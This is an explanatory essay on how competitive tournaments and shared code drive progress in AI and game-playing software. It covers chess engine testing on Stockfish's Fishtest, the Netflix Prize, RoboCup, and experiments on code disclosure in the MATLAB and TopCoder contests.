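# Competitive tournaments and shared code as drivers of AI progress

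## What a capability tournament is

A capability tournament is a contest in which an organiser ranks computer programs or robots by a common score on a fixed task. Most repeat every year or stay open for months, so an entrant who loses can change something and try again. Chess programs have competed in this way since 1970. Go programs, soccer-playing robots and systems that predict film ratings followed, and the website Kaggle now runs contests on almost any kind of data. The entrants are often university groups, companies and hobbyists who never meet, but in some contests they can read and reuse each other's code.

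It isn't obvious whether many people who compete on a common score, and sometimes share their code, improve a technology faster than the same people would working apart. A prize gives entrants a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves, and a thousand teams on one task will waste effort on the same dead ends. But a common score lets everyone see at once that something worked, and shared code lets the next person start from the best existing system instead of rebuilding it.

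### The cycle and its five settings

In each cycle, an organiser publishes a task, usually with data or a simulator for practice. Each entrant builds a system and submits either the system or only its answers. A program scores the submission, and the organiser adds the result to a public leaderboard. Some entrants then reveal how their systems work, by choice or because they must. The others compare the new scores with their own, borrow what they can and submit again. Automatic scoring makes the cycle fast because no jury has to read the submissions. The open-source chess project Stockfish runs a cycle of this kind continuously, using volunteers' computers to play the test games.

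The organiser shapes the cycle through five settings: the task, the score, who may enter, what entrants disclose, and what earns a reward.

The task has to stay the same long enough for people to measure progress on it. Akiyama, Dorer and Lau give an example from simulated robot soccer in *On the Progress of Soccer Simulation Leagues*. Between 2003 and 2007 the organisers of the two-dimensional league made no major changes to the simulator, so Gabel and colleagues could compare teams from different years, and they found that newer champions always beat older ones. But if a task never changes, people may specialise in its oddities. RoboCup's *Objective* commits the robot soccer organisers to reviewing the rules every year to move the leagues closer to the real world. Changing the task makes results from different years hard to compare, as happened in 2026, when the three-dimensional simulation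 league adopted a new simulator, new robot models and teams of seven.

Win counts can also become a poor way to separate the entrants. According to *The future of computer chess tournaments*, an account of the 2023 world championships, games between the top programs now tend to end in draws unless one side has much weaker hardware. The organisers responded by shortening the thinking time, which made room for twice as many games, and by starting playoff games from positions chosen to produce a winner.

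Tournaments differ in how much entrants disclose and when. An entrant can release a binary (the compiled program, which others can run but not easily read), a written description of the method, or the source code. Under intermediate disclosure, rivals see each submission's code during the contest, while under final disclosure they see it only at the end. A written description can omit details that others need to rebuild a system. Joseph Sill, an entrant in the Netflix Prize, set out to rebuild a leading team's system from its published paper, but such papers left out details that determined whether a model worked. Sill (2010) recalls in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* that working out these details sometimes took him weeks.

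### Five long-running cases

The Association for Computing Machinery, an American society of computer scientists, held its first chess championship for programs in 1970, and a world championship followed in 1974. These events gave researchers who typically worked alone a chance to meet and share ideas, according to the Computer History Museum's *Shall We Play a Game?* The world championship has an open-hardware event, where entrants may use any computer, and a software event, where every program runs on the same kind of computer. In the 2023 open event, one program ran on a cluster of 100 processors with 32 cores each, while another ran on a single 32-core processor. Entrants may also bring an opening book, which is a library of stored opening moves. In the Top Chess Engine Competition, a separate league for chess programs ("engines"), all the engines play on one powerful computer, without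 opening books, from starting positions that the organisers select.

Go programs have competed at the Computer Olympiad, a recurring event for game-playing software, since it began in 1989. From the mid-2000s, programmers could also connect their programs to online servers. One of these, the Computer Go Server, paired programs around the clock and rated each one. The programs usually ran on their authors' own machines, and authors could keep their source code private.

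The Netflix Prize ran from 2 October 2006 to 2009. In its rules, Netflix (2006), then a film rental company, offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year for an improvement of at least 1% on the previous mark. Entry was free and open to anyone except the company's staff and contractors, their families, and residents of Quebec and six countries. Each team could at first make one submission a week, but the company soon changed the limit to one a day, according to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*. A winner had to license the method to the company, which would publish a description of it but not the source code.

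Kaggle, which launched in 2010, hosts many such contests. A company or research group supplies the data, and usually the prize money, and anyone who registers can submit. Rules vary, but entrants may typically post code for everyone to read while the competition runs, and may not share it privately with another team. The site shows a provisional ranking during the contest and computes the final one on data it has held back.

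RoboCup, the robot soccer championship, began in Nagoya in 1997 with 40 teams, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Its founders set the goal that by the middle of the century, a team of autonomous humanoid robots would beat the reigning human World Cup winners under the official rules. On 5 July 2026, two humanoid teams played eleven against eleven for the first time, and B-Human of Bremen beat HTWK Robots of Leipzig 4–0, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). The championship has separate leagues for physical and simulated robots, and most require teams to qualify. To qualify for the 2026 two-dimensional simulation league, a new team had to submit recordings of games against two of the previous year's top four teams and a paper on its methods.

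RoboCup has the most detailed rules on code of the five. Akiyama and colleagues explain that teams in the simulation leagues must let their binaries be published after the event, but can choose whether to release their source code. Under the three-dimensional league's 2026 rules (RoboCup, 2026), a team may not include any part of a rival's binary in its own program, but it may build on source code that others have released if it follows the licence. Teams that break these rules are disqualified. Teams in the two-dimensional league must also declare in their papers any outside code or ideas they use. Under RoboCup's *Call for Participation*, those that don't may be banned for that year and the next.

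| Contest | Task | Score | Who may enter | Is code open? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess championships | Beat other programs | Points from games | Authors of programs | Author's choice | Title |
| Go events | Beat other programs | Points or a rating | Authors of programs | Author's choice | Title or rating |
| Netflix Prize | Predict film ratings | Average error on hidden ratings | Almost anyone | No; winners' methods appear in a description | $1 million, and $50,000 a year |
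| Kaggle | Mostly prediction; varies | Varies with the task | Almost anyone who registers | Entrant's choice, during the contest | Money, medals, site ranking |
| RoboCup simulation | Beat other teams at soccer | Match points, then goals | Teams that qualify | Binaries afterwards; source by choice | Title |

As a general rule, none of these organisers requires every entrant to show source code to rivals during the contest. When people build on each other's code, it is mostly because someone chose to publish it. Some winners do, including B-Human, which took the world title in RoboCup's Standard Platform League, where all teams use the same robot, in 2009, 2010 and 2011. *On B-Human's Code Releases in the Standard Platform League* (Röfer and Laue, 2013) reports that the team had been releasing its software since 2008 without any obligation to do so. The team still publishes most of its code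 every year, according to B-Human (2026).

### Scoring games: the Elo rating

A win at chess or Go means little until one knows who lost. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, deals with this by giving each player a number inferred from all of its results. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and let d be player A's rating minus player B's. The formula then predicts A's average score per game against B:

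$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Suppose a program rated 2,900 plays one rated 2,800. Then d = 100, 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.562, and E = 1/1.562, or roughly 0.64. Over 100 games the stronger program should score about 64 points. The formula doesn't distinguish between ways of reaching that total, such as 64 wins and 36 losses, or 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses. Conversely, a program that scores 64% against an opponent has performed as if it were rated 100 points higher. A lead of 400 rating points predicts a score of about 91%.

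The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player on a list changes no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players who have played each other, directly or through common opponents, and 3,000 on one list need not equal 3,000 on another. Within a pool, though, anyone could follow a chess program's progress by its rating. Most research fields lack such a measure, and RoboCup lists it among the main reasons chess succeeded as a "standard problem" (a shared task on which researchers can compare methods).

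### Scoring predictions: training data and hidden test data

Prediction contests need a different safeguard, because a program that learns from examples can also memorise them. A lookup table of every known film rating would make no errors on those ratings but could not predict any others. Organisers therefore give entrants training data with the answers included, and score their programs on separate test data. A test set is called hidden if entrants cannot see its answers.

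Netflix released more than 100 million ratings as training data, from over 480,000 customers and nearly 18,000 titles. For a further 2.8 million or so pairs of customer and film it gave the date of the rating but withheld the number of stars. It drew these pairs from the customers' most recent ratings, so the task resembled the company's real problem of guessing what people would like next. The score was the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

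$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{predicted}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2}$$

If a system predicts 3.5, 4 and 2 stars where the customers gave 4, 4 and 1, the errors are 0.5, 0 and 1. Their squares average about 0.42, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is about 0.65. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the RMSE more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the part of the data that decided the prize, and the winner had to lower it to 0.8572.

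The company also split the hidden ratings at random into a "quiz" set and a "test" set, and did not tell entrants which pairs belonged to which. It posted quiz scores on the leaderboard but kept test scores to itself, and only the test scores counted for the prize. It split the ratings because every published score leaks a little information about the hidden answers, so an entrant who submits hundreds of times can start to fit the quirks of the quiz set. The test set gives a more reliable measure because entrants don't see their scores on it.

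Tournaments between programs have no test set in this sense, but they have a similar problem. The organisers of the 2023 chess championships disabled opening books during the playoffs because they feared that an entrant would store the moves of a game it had won and replay them from the same starting position, which would have tested memory. RoboCup bars teams in the three-dimensional simulation league from changing their software once a round has begun.

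### The common task method

The modern prediction contest owes much to American research on speech recognition. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, resumed funding that field in the mid-1980s after a break of about ten years, with a new way of managing it. From 1987 it organised most of its speech and language research around formal evaluations, in which several teams worked on the same well-defined problem with shared data and a quantitative score. The arrangement was intended partly to guard against fraud, but it also made technical communication faster and lowered the barrier for newcomers. Mark Liberman, a language researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, calls it the "common task" approach. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) reports that he also noticed participants falling into a tight loop of adjusting a model, submitting it and trying again.

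David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, draws on this history to argue that a field speeds up sharply when it combines three practices: shared data, shared code that anyone can re-run at once, and challenges with a public score. The process stalls if any one is missing, because researchers need a challenge to agree on what counts as better and common data to compare results. His example of a contest without shared code is the Netflix Prize, where entrants could see that a rival had improved but could not build directly on the rival's work. Outsiders also cannot check whether a narrow win in such a contest was luck. When all three practices are in place, reproducing a result takes almost no effort, and competitors copy each new leader and make small improvements. Donoho credits this process, more than any particular invention such as deep learning, with the rapid progress of AI in the decade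 before 2023.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly Donoho's long experience and a set of examples. Computing power also grew enormously in the same years (perhaps 10,000-fold worldwide since the start of the smartphone era, by his estimate), and his examples do not separate the two causes. His history is also hard to reconcile with the claim that all three practices are necessary. He writes that challenges took the recognition of faces, fingerprints and irises from poor to human-level performance over several decades, yet he lists DARPA's biometric contests among those without shared code. A field can apparently make great progress with a common score but no open code. Measuring how much open code adds would require comparing contests that differ in little besides their disclosure rules.

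## Testing small changes reliably: chess engines

Someone who copies a top chess engine and changes a few lines needs to know whether the change helped, which is hard to find out at home. After Stockfish 17 came out in September 2024, two hobbyists matched it against the previous version, 16.1, and posted their results in the same forum thread, *Stockfish 17*. Uski played 400 games and found a gain of about 1 Elo point, while the other hobbyist played 200 games and found a gain of 30. The two results don't really conflict, because matches this short have 95% margins of error of about 24 and 29 points, respectively.

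### How many games a small gain needs

Suppose a new version of an engine is 2 Elo points stronger than the old one. By the Elo formula its expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2/400}} \approx 0.5029$$

so it should collect about 503 points from 1,000 games instead of 500. If 60% of the games end in draws, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.316 points, and the average of n games has a standard error of 0.316/√n. For the 95% margin of error to be as small as the gain itself,

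$$\frac{1.96 \times 0.316}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.0029, \qquad n \approx 46{,}000$$

A developer who plays 46,000 games would still miss a 2-point gain about half the time, because half of all such matches come out below the true value. To have a 5% chance of accepting a worthless change and a 5% chance of missing a 2-point gain, the developer has to play about 131,000 games. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a 1-point gain takes four times as many games as a 2-point one.

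Few programmers could play that many games on their own machines. Gary Linscott, who had written a chess engine before he joined the Stockfish project, recalls in *Personal Projects* that he often had five ideas but only enough computing power to test one. In early 2013 he launched Fishtest, a server that hands out test games to volunteers' computers. In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, he asked for people with at least four spare processor cores, and up to six computers soon played more than 400,000 games. By the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of cores, according to the Stockfish team.

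Open code made this possible, because every volunteer's machine needs the source of the version it is testing. Linscott points out that commercial engine makers usually had to run their tests on their own local clusters.

### One patch's path through Fishtest

To test a patch, or proposed code change, a developer copies Stockfish's source, makes the change, compiles the result and runs a built-in benchmark that counts the positions the modified program examines. This count serves as the program's fingerprint. The developer then submits a link to the code, the fingerprint and a short description. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, each test should contain only one idea, so that a bad idea doesn't pass because it was combined with a good one.

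Each volunteer's computer then downloads a book of opening positions and the source code of the current and modified versions, according to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*. It compiles the two programs, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. Fishtest uses a chi-squared test to compare each volunteer's results with everyone else's and catch machines that behave oddly, as Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains.

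The patched engine first plays at a short time control, with 10 seconds per side for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move. A game takes about half a minute, so rejecting a bad patch takes little computing time. If the patch passes, its author enters it in a longer test with 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move, where a game takes about three minutes. Some changes help an engine only when it has little time to search, and the longer test should reject these.

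A patch that passes both tests goes to the project's maintainers, who may still refuse it, for instance if it adds a lot of code for little benefit. If a patch removes code, the tests only have to show that the engine hasn't become noticeably weaker. Mistakes still get through. In May 2026 a developer reversed a patch already in Stockfish because the two tests its author had cited had not been run on the same code, according to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026).

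### When to stop a test

Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the patch gains nothing (H₀) and that it gains 2 Elo points (H₁). For each result, the program works out how probable it was under each hypothesis, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total:

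$$\text{LLR} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(\text{result}_i \mid H_1)}{P(\text{result}_i \mid H_0)}$$

With 60% draws, the modified version should win 20% of its games under H₀ and about 20.29% under H₁. Each win therefore adds ln(0.2029/0.20), or about 0.0143, to the log-likelihood ratio. A loss subtracts about 0.0145, and a draw changes nothing. Because a loss subtracts slightly more than a win adds, a patch that wins and loses equally often drifts slowly towards rejection.

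The test stops when the total crosses one of two bounds. If α is the acceptable chance of passing a worthless patch and β the acceptable chance of failing a good one, the bounds are

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad \text{and} \quad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates at 5%, the upper bound is ln 19, or about 2.94, and the lower bound is −2.94. A patch therefore passes when its results are 19 times as probable under H₁ as under H₀, and fails when the reverse is true.

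Under the same assumptions, a patch whose true gain is 0 or 2 points needs about 64,000 games on average, roughly half as many as the fixed-size test with the same error rates. A patch that weakens the engine by 10 points fails sooner, after about 6,500 games. A patch worth 1 point, midway between the hypotheses, takes the longest, at about 105,000 games.

Fishtest's own calculation is a little more general. It estimates from the games whatever the hypotheses leave open, such as the share of draws. It also states its hypotheses in "normalised Elo", which divides the gain in score by the spread of the results, so that a test's expected length doesn't depend on the draw rate or the openings. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the usual pairs of hypotheses as 0 and 2 for the short test, and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long one. For a patch with true gain g, where m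 is the midpoint of the pair, the chance of passing is approximately

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.94(g - m)}}$$

If a patch is worth the same at both time controls, its chances are as follows.

| True gain (normalised Elo) | Passes short test | Passes long test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 99% |

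Only about six in 10,000 worthless patches would pass Fishtest's two consecutive tests. This strictness also means that Fishtest rejects most patches that help only a little.

Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If five versions of a worthless idea are tested, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the short test. The Stockfish FAQ limits each idea to four or five tries.

### Scoring games in pairs

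According to a participant in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, Stockfish's developers stopped using balanced openings in their periodic progress tests in June 2023 because so few games had a winner. Testers now often choose openings that give White a large advantage. Pohl (2026), an independent tester, ran 27,000 games from such openings. White won 9,835 of them, Black won 40, and the rest were draws.

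Each engine plays each opening once as White and once as Black. If White wins both games, each engine scores one point, and the result reflects the opening more than the engines. Counting the games separately would treat the win and the loss as random variation and make the result look noisier than it is. Fishtest therefore scores the pair as a unit, with five possible totals: 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points.

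The saving from pair scoring can be calculated from a sample result in Stockfish's instructions, a short test of 38,008 games. The variance per game was 0.133 when games were scored singly and effectively 0.061 when they were scored in pairs, so pair scoring needed only 46% as many games for the same precision. In the longer test of the same patch, with 91,232 games, it needed only 36% as many.

### What the testing yields

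The Stockfish team says developers tested nearly 13,000 changes for Stockfish 15, released in April 2022, and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in the year before the release, or about 77,000 per change tested. Stockfish 15 was 36 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 14, so the changes that were kept added about 0.18 points each on average, although some may have been simplifications not expected to add strength. By the earlier arithmetic, a fixed-size test of a 0.18-point gain would take nearly 6 million games.

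Some people in computer chess doubted that large-scale testing would matter this much. The developer of Houdini, a leading commercial engine, called it "a necessary evil" that anyone could afford, and said the real challenge was to think of ideas. Hair agreed in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*. Linscott replied that on Fishtest everybody could also see which ideas had failed.

The figures for Stockfish 15 suggest that contributors had plenty of ideas but judged them poorly, since about 98% were rejected. But Houdini's author had a point about large gains. The biggest jump between recent releases came in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions. On the independent list Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 12 is 168 points above Stockfish 11 at the shortest time control. That idea had to come from outside Fishtest, which could only check and refine it.

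Developers test almost every idea for Stockfish on Fishtest, so it also provides an unusually good record of their research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures this effort by the number of tests completed per day.

### How fast Stockfish improved

The best evidence on the early years comes from *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, in which the chess engine tester Adam Hair played 57 versions of Stockfish against each other under the same conditions, in 159,600 games. Stockfish 8, from November 2016, was 462 rating points stronger than both the old release 2.3.1 and a development version from February 2013, when Fishtest was starting up, a gain of about 125 points a year. In the months before Fishtest, the programmers had apparently been making their engine worse without noticing. Development versions from December 2012 and January 2013 were 32 and 19 points weaker than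 2.3.1, with an error of about 8 points on each rating.

Open code explains only part of this improvement. Kai Laskos replied to Hair that the closed engines Komodo and Houdini had improved almost as fast, and that the whole field had adopted competent testing within the previous five years or so. A team that kept its code secret could use the same statistics, but it could not have thousands of strangers run its tests.

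When Stockfish 14 was released in July 2021, the Stockfish team said it was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016. That is a gain of about 80 points a year over five years. Later gains are listed below with the differences on two independent lists. The Computer Chess Index gives each engine 8, 60 or 144 seconds per game, plus a little per move, while Pohl gives 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move.

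| Release | Compared with | Stockfish team's figure | Computer Chess Index (8 s, 60 s, 144 s) | Pohl (30 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (April 2022) | 14 | 36 | 52, 49, 36 | – |
| 17 (September 2024) | 16 | up to 46 | 7, 10, 17 | 35 |
| 18 (January 2026) | 17 | up to 46 | 31, 10, 27 | 29 |
| 19 (September 2026) | 18 | up to 44 | – | 30 |

The team's announcements for Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 give the gains as "up to" a figure because they vary with the thinking time, the number of processor cores and the openings. Comparing these figures with the earlier 80 points a year would not reliably measure any slowdown in progress, because the openings changed in 2023. From balanced openings, nearly every game between two recent versions would be a draw, so the measured gain would shrink towards zero.

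The independent lists mostly show smaller gains for the last three releases, though the Computer Chess Index showed larger ones for Stockfish 15 at the two shorter time controls. Pohl uses openings that Fishtest once used, so the long thinking time probably explains his lower figures better than the openings do. His margin of error, about 8 points for most versions, is too small to explain a gap of 14 to 17. The Computer Chess Index uses a different opening book and publishes no margins in its table, so its low figures could come from the openings, chance or both.

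### Why measured gains run high

The stopping rule exaggerates the value of the patches it accepts. A test can reach the upper bound only if the average result so far is above the midpoint of the two hypotheses. In the long test that midpoint is 1.5 normalised points, so even a worthless patch that passes by luck will show a measured gain of more than 1.5. Averaging over every test would balance the lucky results against the unlucky ones, but only the accepted patches go into the program. The Stockfish team later runs a regression test, in which the new version plays an old release, and the gain is typically smaller than the sum of the gains measured for each patch. The regression test is a better guide to progress because nobody uses it to choose the patches.

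Patches that happen to suit the openings in Fishtest's book are still more likely to pass, and they may do worse with another book. The Stockfish FAQ says that tests have confirmed this effect several times. It warns developers not to compare opening books by playing the current version of Stockfish against an older one, because the current book would have an unfair advantage.

Measured gains also depend on the computers used for testing. In late 2025, Stockfish's measured lead over version 17 rose from 32 to about 45 points on one core, and from 29 to about 40 on eight. In the forum thread begun by Uski (2025), *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, Pohl credited part of the jump to new neural networks and part to a patch that speeds up the engine when many single-threaded copies run on one machine. Uski objected that the patch had produced no gain in another tester's matches, and Pohl answered that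 each copy had eight threads in those matches. If Pohl is right, part of the gain appears mainly on machines that run many games at once, as test machines do, and someone running one copy at home would see little of that part.

Fishtest always matches Stockfish against a near-copy of itself, so a patch that exploits a weakness of the previous version can pass even if it does nothing against other engines. Pohl's list has the same limitation, since every program on it plays Stockfish 19. Tournaments against other engines provide a separate check, and Stockfish has done well in them. According to the Stockfish team, when version 15 came out, Stockfish was playing in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship and had won 16 pairs of games without losing a pair.

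## Copying the leader: what studies of shared code found

Because Stockfish's contributors all start from the current best version, few of them work on a very different design. Stockfish's record doesn't show whether sharing code this way speeds up progress, because nobody has run the same project with secret code for comparison. Two groups of researchers have come closer to an answer by studying programming contests. One traced copying line by line through 19 contests in which all the code was public. The other ran an experiment that randomly chose who could read their rivals' code.

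### The MATLAB contests

MathWorks, which makes the programming language MATLAB, ran week-long contests for its users from 1998 to 2012. Each contest set one optimisation problem, such as filling in a generalised sudoku grid or finding a short round trip through a list of cities. No known method reliably finds the best answer to large problems of this type in a reasonable time, so entrants had to look for good approximations and could keep improving them all week.

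The contest website ran each submission on test problems that entrants couldn't see, then published its score, its author's username and its code. Anyone could open the leading program, change it and resubmit it under their own name. Lower scores were better, and Miu (2017), in *Understanding Human Culture*, gives the formula as

$$\text{score} = k_1 \cdot \text{result} + k_2 \, e^{k_3 \cdot \text{runtime}} + k_4 \cdot \max(\text{complexity} - 10,\ 0)$$

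The score combined an entry's result, such as the length of the round trip, with its running time and complexity. The organisers chose constants that made complexity matter much less than the other two. An entrant could therefore take the lead without finding a better answer, just by making the leader's code run faster. *In Praise of Tweaking* gives the example of replacing `x = [1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10]` with `x = 1:10`, which produces the same list in less time. Its author, Gulley, who works for MathWorks and helped to run the contests, says that contestants complained about such edits more than anything else but also kept coming back for them, although the winner got little more than a T-shirt.

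*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to these contests. The average contest had 120 entrants, who submitted about 20 programs each. Only about 6% of entries beat the current leader, but the best program in a contest scored, on average, 40 times better than the first. That factor depends heavily on how bad the first program was, so it is weak evidence of how much sharing code achieved.

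### Measuring who copied whom

Miu and colleagues compared programs by counting the lines they had in common. Two lines matched if they had the same characters in the same order, ignoring spaces and capital letters. If line j appears x_j times in one program and y_j times in another, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\sum_j \min(x_j,\, y_j)}{\sum_j (x_j + y_j)}$$

The measure runs from 0, for programs with no lines in common, to 1, for programs made up of the same lines. If someone copies a 100-line program and replaces five of its lines with five new ones, the two programs share 95 lines, so their similarity is 2 × 95/200, or 0.95. If they shared only eight lines, it would be 0.08.

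Shared lines are good evidence of copying because programmers make up their own variable names, and two people rarely make up the same ones. Programs from the same contest had 200 lines in common on average, compared with 8 for programs from different contests. The formula ignores the order of the lines, but Miu got very similar results with other measures, including one that compares programs character by character. A bigger weakness is that the formula compares text, not ideas, so a copied program with all its variables renamed would seem new, and a brilliant one-line change would count as a near-copy.

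Every entry after the first in a contest contained at least one line from an earlier entry, and only 3.8% of entries were at least half new. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the program that was leading at the time. Only 26% were that similar to programs submitted after the leading one, which suggests that people looked for the best code and didn't simply copy the newest.

The entries also became more alike. The researchers divided each contest into successive batches of entries and counted the distinct lines in each batch. This count fell by about 14% with each tenth of a contest's entries, or by roughly three-quarters over a whole contest.

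Even so, the leading programs combined the work of many people. A typical entry took its lines directly from about three earlier entries. But those entries had copied from others, and when the researchers traced every line back to the entry that introduced it, they found an average of 49 original sources. On average, an entry that took the lead contained code first written by 19 contestants.

### Tweaks and leaps

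Most entries were either very similar to the current leader or very different from it, with few in between. Miu and colleagues call the near-copies "tweaks" and the very different programs "leaps". Among all entries, tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one, depending on how the researchers separated the two. Among entries that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to one. But successful leaps improved the score by an average of 0.0033, about ten times the 0.0003 average for successful tweaks, on a scale that makes the contests comparable. Gains of both kinds varied widely.

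By a rough estimate, leaps produced about 40% of the total progress, although they made up only one in 17 of the entries that took the lead. For every leap, which gained 0.0033, there were 16 tweaks, which gained 0.0003 each, or 0.0048 together. If every entry was either a tweak or a leap, about 8% of tweaks and a little over 1% of leaps succeeded. Counting the failures, the average leap moved the record forward 1.4 to 2 times as far as the average tweak.

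An individual contestant had good reason to prefer tweaks anyway. A tweak might take a few minutes and had about a one in 12 chance of reaching the top of the leaderboard, while a leap could take days and had about a one in 80 chance. Nobody recorded the hours spent on each entry, so it isn't clear which achieved more per hour. But the estimate above probably undervalues leaps, because it leaves out the improvements they made possible for others. Gulley observes that each big shift in the leading code drew many contestants to refine the new leading entry.

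### Looking for a comparison

The MATLAB contests can't show that open code sped up progress, because every contestant had access to it. From 2004, the organisers hid everyone's code for the first two days, but they also hid the scores, and Miu and colleagues left those days out of their analysis.

Miu later ran a small contest of the same kind to test whether keeping people apart for a while helps. She randomly assigned half of the 132 people who had signed up in advance to one large group, whose members could read one another's code all week. She split the other half, without telling them, into three groups that couldn't see each other's code until the fifth day. She expected the separate groups to develop more varied ideas and to overtake the large group once they could combine them.

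After four days, the best program in the large group had improved on the starting score by 25.6%, compared with 20.5%, 14.3% and 20.0% for the best programs in the three small groups. By the end of the week, the improvement was 26.2% for the large group and 24.1% for the small groups. Each small group had settled on its own approach, but together they had produced no more variety than the large group for the amount of code they wrote. When the small groups could read each other's code, they moved to a new approach instead of building on any of the three.

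This is weak evidence in favour of open code. Most of the people who signed up never took part, which left 20 active contestants in the large group and 17 in the others. Two of the best contestants submitted 415 of the large group's last 462 entries. The result might have been different if those two had been in another group.

### The TopCoder experiment

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, made a larger comparison on TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests for clients. Their two-week contest used a real problem from Harvard Medical School. Entrants had to write a program to work out, quickly and accurately, which gene segments had combined to form each of 100,000 genomic sequences.

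The researchers ranked the 733 people who signed up by skill rating, divided the list into sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups. One group had final disclosure, with all code hidden until the end, and another had intermediate disclosure. The mixed group had final disclosure for the first week and intermediate disclosure for the second. Everyone could see scores and rankings throughout, so the groups differed in their access to code but not in their knowledge of the standings.

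Each group competed for $1,000 a week. Under final disclosure, the top five entrants shared all of it, with $500 for first place. Under intermediate disclosure, the top five shared half of it, with $250 for first place. The other half went to the people whose code the top five said they had used.

| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
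| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score needed to be in the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The group with open code reached the best score with less than a third as many submissions as the group with hidden code. Of the 33 members who submitted anything, 30 also read other people's programs, about 34 each on average. The top tenth of the group scored at least 94, so the high scores weren't limited to one exceptional entrant. But the median entrant did no better than under final disclosure. Perhaps many entrants gave up before the best code appeared, or couldn't work out how to improve it.

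Open code also seems to have reduced effort. Those who took part with open code made an average of 3.0 submissions each, compared with 6.9 under final disclosure. (Boudreau and Lakhani print the first figure as 3.9, which doesn't fit their totals.) Submissions are an imperfect measure of effort, because someone who can study other people's results has less need to test their own ideas. But in a survey that about 60% of participants answered, those with open code reported working fewer hours, an average of 10 compared with 14.

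Three experts checked every program for ten basic techniques, and the researchers counted each combination of techniques as a separate approach. The open group tried 19 approaches and the hidden group tried 27. This gap doesn't prove much on its own, because the open group submitted fewer programs, and fewer programs usually means fewer approaches. The open group tried more approaches per submission than the hidden group.

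The clustering of submissions is better evidence that the open group searched more narrowly. Two programs picked at random from the open group had a 15% chance of using the same approach, compared with 10% in the hidden group. Boudreau and Lakhani also report that every program in the open group used an approach from the more promising half, ranked by the best score anyone had achieved with each approach. This finding is partly circular, because the open group's own high scores helped determine which approaches counted as promising.

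### Code, prizes or chance?

The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one group for each rule. People in the open group built on each other's work, so their scores aren't independent, and a single strong entrant whose code everyone copied early on could have raised all the top scores. Matching the groups on skill makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Boudreau and Lakhani added the mixed group partly as a check, and it came between the other two on entry, submissions, approaches and best score. This is mildly reassuring, but a group would come in the middle on any one measure by luck a third of the time, and the four measures are probably correlated.

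The fall in the number of people taking part is also less certain. Boudreau and Lakhani report that it is statistically significant, and more so after they adjust for skill. But in a simple test on the raw counts, 33 out of 244 against 46 out of 245, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The fall in submissions is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

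The prizes also differed between the groups. In the open group, the best program could win at most $250 a week, half as much as in the hidden group. Entrants could also earn money if others reused their code, but they couldn't know in advance whether anyone would. Some people may have stayed away because of the smaller prize and not because rivals could read their work. Because the experiment tested open code and shared prizes together, its results don't show how much of the fall in effort came from each.

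### The trade-off between incentives and reuse

Boudreau and Lakhani describe a trade-off between incentives and reuse. Open code saves others from rediscovering an advance, but it leaves the author with less to gain from making one, because a rival can add a small improvement and finish ahead. An organiser can try to restore the incentive by paying people whose code is reused, but it is hard to measure how much each person contributed to a program. In the TopCoder experiment, the organisers had to rely on what entrants told them.

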